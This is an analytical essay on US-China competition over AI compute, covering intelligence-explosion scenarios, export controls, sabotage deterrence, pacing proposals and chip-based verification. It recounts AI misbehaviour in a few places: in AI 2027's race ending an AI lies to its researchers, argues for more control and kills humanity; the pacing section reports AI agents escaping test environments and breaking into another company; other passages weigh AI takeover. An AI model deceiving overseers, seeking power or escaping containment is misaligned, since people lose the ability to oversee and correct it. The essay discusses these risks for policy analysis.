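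Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* why he and his co-authors still expect a fast intelligence explosion. Sceptics point to a shortage of compute, which slows AI research, and a shortage of factories, which slows the automation of everything else. If both limits held, AI would have to help build chip factories before it could get much smarter, which would take decades. Alexander and his co-authors accept the factory limit but think better researchers can get around much of the compute limit by using the same compute more efficiently.

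Davidson and colleagues leave open which view is right, and their three paths show what would follow from each.

- On the **gradual** path, software and better chip designs aren't enough, so AI has to build more fabs. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and eventually speeds up until effective compute doubles within months or less.
- On the **bumpy** path, a software explosion raises effective compute about a thousandfold and then slows down. Chips and factories later drive a second explosion, which also starts slowly.
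- On the **rapid** path, software alone raises effective compute at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI is good enough to shorten the delays in chipmaking and construction, so there is no pause before the next stage.

A thousandfold gain is roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or three years of progress at the recent rate. On the bumpy path, an American leader might therefore be three years' worth of progress ahead when software progress stalls, and then have to wait years for new fabs. China could use that time to copy the software and build industrial capacity. On the rapid path, the leader would be at least six years ahead in software and could start expanding industry immediately. Davidson and colleagues note that few people have studied the gradual and bumpy paths, although these two give countries with strong industry the most time.

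### How the leader changes with timing

The next table combines these scenarios with the evidence on chips and factories. Its lower rows are more speculative, because they depend on how well Chinese chipmaking does over the next decade.

| AI research fully automated | Explosion takes months | One to three years | Many years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | An American company | US, with help from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | US at first, but China could catch up through industry |
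| Early 2030s | US if chip controls hold, otherwise a close race | Close race if China has its own EUV machines, otherwise US | China has the better chance |
| Late 2030s | Whichever country then has more chips | Could be either | China has the better chance |

The first column depends heavily on how well the US enforces its chip controls. AI Futures Project expects a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink almost to nothing by 2030 if enforcement is poor, but thinks a strong lead could last until 2035 or beyond if it is strict. Rhodium's range for the compute gap in 2030, from 3 to 17, is wide enough for policy to matter just as much.

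*A 2032 Takeoff Story* uses two branches that start on the same date to show how the length of an intelligence explosion could decide its outcome. In the fast branch, an American company finds an algorithm that learns from a thousandth of the data, and it has superintelligence by the end of the summer. China's spies can copy the company's code but not the months of training on data from its users. In the slow branch, AI improves by learning on the job, several companies discover how to do this, and the race becomes a contest to deploy the most AI.

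China wins that contest because its chips are cheaper. By 2034, a Chinese company pays $500 for as much computing power as an H100 provides, while an American company pays $2,500. Although Americans spend two to three times as much in total, China still gets about twice as much computing power. China also has 200 million robots in 2032, five times as many as the US, and uses them to build fabs.

This probably happens too early in the story, which has China making a tenth as many advanced chips as the West in 2025, adjusted for quality, and closing the gap by about 30% a year. IFP estimates that China's AI chip output in 2026 will be 1–2% of America's. Starting from there and catching up at the same rate, China would need another 15 to 18 years to draw level, which would be in the early 2040s. The author has also become less optimistic about Chinese lithography and now sees only about a 30%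 chance that it advances as fast as in the story. Robots could speed up fab construction, but China would need very good ones well before 2034.

### Views from outside the United States

American allies have little influence in *AI 2027*, which fits *Europe 2031*'s estimate that Europe has very little of the world's AI compute. OpenBrain had agreed to show its models to the UK's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it decides that this covers only public releases, so the UK government knows nothing about the internal models. Close allies get limited access to one of them in August 2027, when the US government wants their goodwill in case of a conflict. Neither the Netherlands nor South Korea uses its position in the chip supply chain to demand more. That makes sense if the explosion lasts only months, but a longer one would give both countries time to bargain.

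*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* found that, in the first few days after *AI 2027* was published, many Chinese-language reports left out DeepCent and the race with the US and concentrated on the technology. Others softened or removed the passages about Chinese espionage. This coverage is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately think, and Beijing's decisions in these scenarios are guesses by people far from Beijing. One of those guesses, that China would pool its AI companies by mid-2026, has already turned out wrong.

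### What the losing side might do

A country that expects to lose the race can try to stop it. In a footnote to *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner warned that countries would have a strong incentive to disable a rival's AI clusters before the rival could use superintelligence to build missile defences or drone swarms, because an attack after that would come too late.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases a theory of deterrence on this incentive. They expect a state to sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating the world through AI, with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centres. If every government knows this, none can safely try for dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If they are right, having the most chips might not be enough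 to win, because the leader would also need to protect its chips or reassure its rivals.

Sabotage rarely changes the result in these scenarios. In *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks on DeepCent do little damage because China has disconnected its main site from outside networks. In August, the Pentagon draws up plans to bomb Chinese data centres, while hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan. In the slow branch of *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, the US attacks first because it thinks it is losing. China responds with a blockade of Taiwan that cuts America's supply of new chips by 40%. American drones later hit Chinese data centres but fail to stop the decisive training run, and the US surrenders.

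Physical attacks would have to be very large to remove the American lead in compute. Amazon's Indiana site, the largest in the US, uses only about 3% of the power that American AI chips consume. Destroying ten sites of that size would reduce a tenfold national lead to about sevenfold. A single developer could lose a much larger share, because one such site could hold over a quarter of the compute of an average top-five American developer. Sabotage might therefore more easily change which American company leads than which country leads.

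China's compute is easier to disrupt without an attack because much of it is in rented data centres abroad. Cyberattacks are harder to assess for both sides, since a hacker who quietly corrupts experiments could slow a project without destroying any chips.

Deterrence also needs time and good intelligence about the rival. A government might not notice a software explosion inside a company until it was nearly over. A full-stack explosion would be visible for years as mines, fabs and power plants were built, so the weaker side would have many more chances to interfere. Long explosions give China time to build, but they also leave more time for either country to start a war.

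The largest gap in the argument for an American lead is the possibility of a war over Taiwan. One reader of *Why America Wins* was surprised that the scenario did not include a Chinese invasion in 2025 or 2026. *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, a story posted on a forum, depicts the destruction of TSMC. The United States and China rush to build a replacement, which takes more than four years, and neither can add much compute for about five. OpenBrain still has the largest cluster, but it can't train a model more than ten times as large as its current ones, while China pools everything it has.

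Even a country that wins the industrial race might not be safe enough to dictate terms. A commenter on *A 2032 Takeoff Story* argued that the loser could use weaker but still superhuman AI to develop cheap weapons of mass destruction. North Korea deterred an American attack in the 1990s with ordinary artillery aimed at Seoul, which gave it time to build nuclear weapons. By this argument, the US in the story would not have had to surrender, and the two countries would have deterred each other.

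### Winners that aren't countries

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the US wins the race, but this doesn't protect it from its own AI. OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their AI has been lying to them, but they continue because China is only months behind. The AI uses the race as an argument for giving it more control. According to AI Futures Project's summary of the plot, the government lets the AI build robots, and once there are enough, it kills everyone with a bioweapon. The fast branch of *A 2032 Takeoff Story* also ends with an American company's AI destroying humanity, though much later. Neither of the two 2028 scenarios in Anthropic's paper includes anything like this, although Anthropic warns that a close race would make companies less careful.

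A lead can reduce this danger only if whoever holds it is willing to give some of it up. Aschenbrenner wanted the US to have a two-year lead partly so that it could pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make its AI safe. A two-month lead would be too short for that. AI Futures Project had imagined OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but found in February that the real gap between the leading American companies was zero to two months. A company that paused for six months would be overtaken by another American company before China caught up, so the national lead of about seven months is useful for safety only if the American companies slow down together.

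The small gap also makes it hard to predict which company would benefit from America's chips. In *AI 2027*, the White House prepares to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry, to give other companies' data centres to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%, but *AI 2027* predicts a legal and political nightmare if the other companies resist. Without such a step, the United States could have most of the world's AI compute but no single project much larger than its rivals.

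If one company pulled far ahead, the government might not control it. In the story's other ending, OpenBrain slows down, brings in outside researchers and builds a superintelligence that obeys a committee of company executives and government officials. The committee happens to use its power well. Davidson and colleagues warn that the leaders of such a project could instead use their AI to carry out a coup, and the country with the most chips would then lose control of its own government.

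## National strategies and policy choices

The US government wants the best AI chips and models to stay American and other countries to buy them. China's government wants AI used throughout its economy and a chip industry that needs no foreign suppliers. Most other countries have no frontier AI developer, and their governments are competing to attract data centres.

### What governments are trying to do

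In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House said the US should deny advanced compute to its adversaries, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and its key parts, and press allies to match those controls. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, testified in June 2026 that this had not yet happened. Chip policy had in some ways moved in the opposite direction. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China if it paid a 25% fee on the sales (Babic and Wong 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls the rule that followed in January a "notable recalibration" of US controls. Since Feith's testimony, the administration has moved closer to the original plan by restricting remote access.

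The administration also promotes exports through its American AI Exports Program, which offers partner countries packages of American chips, models and other AI technology. Another initiative, Pax Silica, brings partners together to secure the supply chain.

China's main AI programme, AI Plus, aims to bring AI into manufacturing, healthcare, scientific research, education and government services. According to congressional testimony by Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution, the latest Five-Year Plan makes robots a major priority and calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through US-led export controls, above all on semiconductors. Robotics is also a key target for a new $138 billion state venture capital fund. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* describes a separate $295 billion plan for AI infrastructure, which is less than half of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend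 in 2026 alone.

In October 2026, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but not to serve foreign customers through websites or apps. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. ChinaTalk adds that until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The proposed controls would let Beijing keep a very strong model inside the country while Chinese companies still sold access to it abroad.

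The European Union (EU) has promised up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each. If all the chips were B300s, the five sites together would have just over a third of the compute of one average top-five American developer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the EU's long consultation process to make them much slower to build than commercial sites. Britain is creating AI Growth Zones with cheaper electricity and faster planning approval, and hopes to speed up grid connections there by up to five years.

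Japan has focused more on chips. In 2024, its government announced ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) of support for chips and AI by 2030, and it is funding Rapidus, a company that plans to make 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido. South Korea wants to become one of the world's top three AI powers. Nvidia agreed in 2025 to supply more than 260,000 chips to the South Korean government and companies, but building a large data centre there takes about 40 months. One major transmission line, due in 2019, is eight years late.

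### Does Beijing want artificial general intelligence?

Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to improve many industries, rather than to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match humans at most tasks. Chan thinks this is partly by choice and partly because China has too few chips and too little capital. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) gives a similar account, noting that Xi Jinping often calls AI "application-oriented" and that Wuhan is testing a "city brain" that links traffic cameras and other sensors to self-driving vehicles. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) also argues that the idea of a race is too simple a description of the two countries' goals.

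Chan's own testimony contains some evidence against this view. DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about building AGI. Chan compares China's chip programme to the Manhattan Project, and says a laboratory in Shenzhen has already built a prototype EUV machine, though commercial use is probably years away. The programme shows how much Beijing will spend on AI hardware, but it does not prove that Beijing wants AGI, because a country that depended on AI for its factories and hospitals would also want a secure supply of chips.

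Official goals are weak evidence of what a government will do. A government that expects to lose a race has little reason to announce that it is competing, and it could change its mind within months if an American company automated its own research.

Beijing's present goals would hardly matter in a full-stack explosion, because China would need the same robots, power stations and fabs that it already wants for everyday AI, but those goals would matter much more in a software explosion. If Beijing is not preparing for a software explosion, China's limited stock of chips will probably be spread across many companies and in use serving customers when one begins.

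### Building compute across allied democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that no democracy, not even the US, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. They want a loose network of partners that build, use and govern AI together. The US generated about 4,300 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023 and China generated 9,500, but the US, its major allies and India together generate well over China's total. Allies also have money to invest, and Norway's sovereign wealth fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. Spreading sites across countries might also reduce local opposition, since no community would have to host so many.

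One study mainly advises governments to connect data centres faster instead of subsidising them. In its model, a one-year delay would move the US from second to fifth place among ten countries, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Some delays are cheap to fix. Developers file many speculative requests for grid connections, but industry insiders say two-thirds of data centre requests "vanish" when applicants have to pay. Texas lets power plants connect before all grid upgrades are complete and reduces their output when the lines are full. It connects projects in two to three years, while other states typically take five to seven. Subsidies can be far more expensive. India's twenty-year tax holiday could cost over half a billion dollars for a single 100-megawatt site.

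This plan's weakness is that it adds sites but no chips. As long as shortages of memory and advanced processors limit the total number of chips, each one sent to Germany is one fewer for the US. That chip would also come into use about 18 months later than it would in the US if work on both sites began at the same time. The coalition will become more useful if the US runs short of power, which could happen around 2028.

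Allies would also gain leverage over the US. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare hosting AI data centres to membership of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, and think that a bloc with even a single-digit share of world compute could do real damage by taking it offline. Allies may consider that leverage a good reason to join. Washington may be less keen, but it can't assume that allies will wait, because France and the UAE are already planning a data centre venture worth more than $30 billion.

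The coalition would make little difference in a software explosion that lasted only months, because the explosion would be over before a new site opened. It would matter most in a full-stack explosion, when the US would need German, Japanese and South Korean factories as well as places to put chips.

### Exporting chips to partners

Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, argues that the US should export advanced compute to the world except China. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* has the broader aim of making American AI the global default. Unlike Carnegie's coalition, an export policy can include partners that are not democracies, such as Saudi Arabia.

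CSIS compares AI infrastructure to the Suez Canal. Britain opposed the canal's construction, but its trade came to depend on the route, and in 1875 it bought the Egyptian government's 44% stake. CSIS worries that developing countries could come to depend on Huawei for AI infrastructure. Huawei already installs telecoms networks in many of them and can offer a government a data centre with chips, cloud software, training and maintenance. Even a weaker chip can be attractive as part of an affordable package. CSIS wants two US government lenders, the International Development Finance Corporation and the Export-Import Bank, to help American companies make competing offers.

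However, Huawei can't yet supply many countries. It was expected to make at most 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, and each one it exports leaves fewer for Chinese developers. Its packages could become a serious threat once Chinese fabs produce far more chips. Until then, China's free open-weight models will probably spread faster than its chips, and partners can run those models on American hardware.

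Exports to the UAE seem to directly reduce the US chip supply only slightly. The UAE may import 500,000 chips a year, which would be about 7% of American companies' 2026 output if all were B300s, and American companies will use some of the imported chips. Smuggling is a bigger concern, because chips that reach China through a partner strengthen the rival the policy is meant to contain.

In a short, software-driven intelligence explosion, the US would be better off keeping its chips at home. CNAS (2025) argues that the country with the strongest compute base can run more experiments and that its advantages reinforce each other. In a longer explosion, the US could trade chips for energy, minerals and factory space. A partner would have a strong reason to stay loyal, because its share of the world's compute would shrink quickly without new chips.

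### Pacing the frontier

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI later backed the idea. The Center for American Progress noted that leading companies had endorsed coordinated pacing without beginning a formal pause.

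Parrack argues that the US has room to slow down because its compute lead over China is worth several years, though its research lead is only a few months. An American lab with far more chips could match a Chinese lab's research speed with a fraction of its own compute and use the rest for customers, safety and security. A slower pace may not delay American labs much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of this. It would also give American labs time to improve their security, without which Parrack considers the research lead close to an illusion, since China could steal much of it overnight.

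In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of compute that AI companies spend on capabilities research. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, and independent auditors would check the figures. In their example, a company spends 64% of its compute on making AI more capable and 19% on serving customers. They estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They doubt a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to set up a more durable arrangement.

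Whether the US could adopt that cap without falling behind China depends on which estimate of the compute gap is right. The table compares a capped American developer with a Chinese one that continues to use 64% of its compute for research. It uses Parrack's exponent of about 0.5 and assumes both developers have equally good AI.

| Compute of the American developer relative to its Chinese rival | Relative research speed under a 15% cap | Cap at which the two would be equally fast |
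|---|---|---|
| 10 times (top-five averages) | 1.5 times | 6% |
| 6 times (low end of that estimate) | 1.2 times | 11% |
| 3.5 times (Parrack's estimate) | 0.9 times | 18% |
| 2.1 times (top five Chinese developers pool their chips) | 0.7 times | 30% |

Even in the last row, the US would not fall behind immediately. If China kept up a steady pace and could not copy American work, a seven-month lead would last almost two years. Slower progress at the American frontier would also leave Chinese companies less to copy.

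Parrack takes seriously the possibility that export controls fail. Sebastian Mallaby of CFR told The Wire China that he supported the controls in 2023, when they seemed likely to keep frontier AI out of China, but he now argues that they have failed. They clearly haven't kept Chinese models more than a few months behind. Pacing depends more on the compute gap, though, and most estimates of that gap are still large. If it shrank to 3 to 1, the low end of Rhodium's range for 2030, an American developer would need to devote 21% of its compute to research to match its Chinese rival. A strict cap would then be risky, but a looser one would still be workable.

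The US might also lose its lead without noticing. An American developer that found itself three months behind could return to full research spending. With ten times the compute and AI about as good as its rival's, it would catch up in about six weeks. But if China had secretly automated its AI research, its models might already be much better by the time American intelligence agencies found out. So a US that was pacing its AI development would need good information about Chinese AI and a rule that let companies speed up quickly.

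Opponents of pacing would rather increase the US lead. Croucher (2026), in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*, argues that the US can't risk losing its edge once AI starts building AI. Dan Wang, in an essay for Freedom Frequency, urges Americans to settle their fears about AI so that the country can pull ahead. But in an AP-NORC poll cited by josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly.

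### Would China slow down too?

In AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), Hal Brands argues that a US government considering a slowdown must make a serious effort to ensure that China shows similar restraint. Parrack's numbers suggest that the US could slow down somewhat without securing Chinese restraint. The essay *America First* raises the same possibility, on the grounds that only the US can currently produce a frontier model.

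The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) doubts that China would keep an agreement. It argues that American courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. It also argues that China gains if everyone else slows down, because China is behind. As precedents, it cites German evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls the claim that China would race ahead if the US slowed down "complete BS".

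Even if China is willing to negotiate, it might reject the terms. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants Washington to use the threat of throttling China as leverage. *Before parity*, in China Books Review, argues that Beijing may not negotiate credibly until its AI is as good as America's, just as the Soviet Union did not negotiate credibly over nuclear weapons until it had caught up. In the meantime, the two countries could agree that whenever one country's model crosses a defined threshold, the other gets time to strengthen its defences.

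That more modest agreement seems easier to reach, because neither side would have to accept a permanent ranking. But companies would have to reveal models they might prefer to keep secret, and the agreement would not stop a software explosion. Pacing matters most for that type of explosion, because construction already slows progress that depends on building fabs and power stations.

### Checking agreements through chips

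An agreement to slow AI development would need a way to catch cheating. Advanced chips come from a few factories, so chipmakers could add features that help inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing such rules and rates how close each is to working.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' records, power monitoring, inspections of data centres |
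| Near-term | Software that checks a chip's location, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research | Meters that count a chip's operations, proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only if several governments approve |

Location checks are among the most practical measures. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. A few dozen servers could cover the necessary area, and Ansari cites a cost estimate of under $1 million over several years.

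A meter on the chip would be more useful for enforcing a limit on training. One design puts 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, each with up to 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the blocks would use at most about 0.5% of them. Each block would stop working after a set amount of computation unless a regulator renewed the licence. Nobody has built a working prototype of such a meter.

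Another approach is to have the developer save copies of a model at regular points during training. An inspector could then rerun short stretches of it to check that the model came from the declared run.

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least ready. Chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop meters and another four years to get them into wide use, which would take until at least 2032. Wide use could come sooner because the stock of chips is growing so fast. If it kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chips without meters would make up only 16% of the total after two years. Even so, meters would arrive too late for an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028.

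Developers could also make a secret project harder to spot by training on computers spread across continents, as they have already done for models with up to 10 billion parameters, or by splitting a large run among several cloud companies. An inspector who looked only for large training runs might miss AI research, since AI systems doing research use the same kind of chips, in much the same way, as those serving customers. A complete halt would therefore be much easier to verify than a 15% cap.

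No design could stop a government's own laboratories from taking a chip apart and changing it. Ansari thinks chips that show evidence of tampering would be enough, as in nuclear inspections, because altering thousands of them one by one would be impractical. Political resistance may be harder to overcome, because few countries would want to depend on chips that a foreign government could switch off.

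Monitoring AI chips with built-in meters depends on chipmaking staying as concentrated as it is now, which it might not. Nvidia can add a meter to its own chips but not to Huawei's, and smuggled chips already in China have none. Export controls push Chinese companies towards domestic chips, so the US may have to choose between keeping chips from China and selling it chips that inspectors can monitor. There might be time to install meters in an AI-technology or full-stack explosion, but in a software explosion inspectors would have to rely on visits, electricity records and cloud companies' data.

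### Keeping power from concentrating

Even if a democratic country led an intelligence explosion, whoever controlled the AI could end its democracy. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, want governments to spread data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and to keep frontier AI available to many parties. No single government or company could then cut off everyone else's access.

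Moving chips abroad does not by itself change who controls them. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and would still own it if the chips were spread across ten countries. A host government could switch off the chips on its territory, but only if it noticed a problem in time. Limiting how much compute one company may own, or guaranteeing access for its rivals, would more directly address the danger of one company controlling too much compute.

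Spreading chips and fabs also has drawbacks. Someone could steal a model from more places, and having more independent developers could make it harder to coordinate the pace of development. Fabs take years to build, so a new one would not help against a coup during a software intelligence explosion. It would, however, reduce the danger that a war over Taiwan stops chip production.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also propose that rivals agree to share power before anyone knows who will win. The US and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits of superintelligence. A country with a 20% chance of winning everything should prefer a guaranteed 20% share, because each additional gain is worth less than the last. If a share's value is proportional to the square root of its size, the guaranteed 20% is worth 2.2 times as much to the likely loser as the gamble. For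 the likely winner, a guaranteed 80% is worth only 1.1 times as much as an 80% chance of everything. Both gain from the deal, but the leader has much less to lose by refusing it. After winning, the leader would also have no reason to keep its promise unless someone could enforce it.

They also suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger point that marks the start of the intelligence explosion, since gradual advances can make it hard to agree that something serious is happening. Their example is AI automating half the work of machine learning researchers. That point may be close, since AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, although this is not quite the same measure.

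### When the race creates the danger

Most of these policies assume that an American lead makes the world safer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give the usual argument that a close race pushes companies to cut corners, while a clear lead leaves time for oversight. But China might see a lead large enough to make the US feel safe as a threat to its survival. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the US gained an overwhelming advantage, and why anyone should assume that the US would still control AI that powerful.

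*Please Don't Win the AI Race* imagines a reversal in which China's public models are about six months ahead and Americans can't tell how far ahead its secret ones are. An American government in that position would probably consider sabotage or war, so it should expect a trailing China to consider them too. The essay concludes that trying to win would be a catastrophic mistake even if superintelligent AI stayed obedient and in the right hands.

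This suggests that a US lead is safer if the US also offers China something, such as a share of the benefits or a limit on its own research that China can check. It doesn't show that the US should let its lead disappear. China might use a lead just as threateningly, and Bauschard agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues.

The pressure to race may come mostly from inside the US. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) notes that American AI companies often cite China as the reason they can't slow down, although they seem to compete most fiercely with each other. A cap that applied to all of them could relieve much of that pressure before China agreed to anything.
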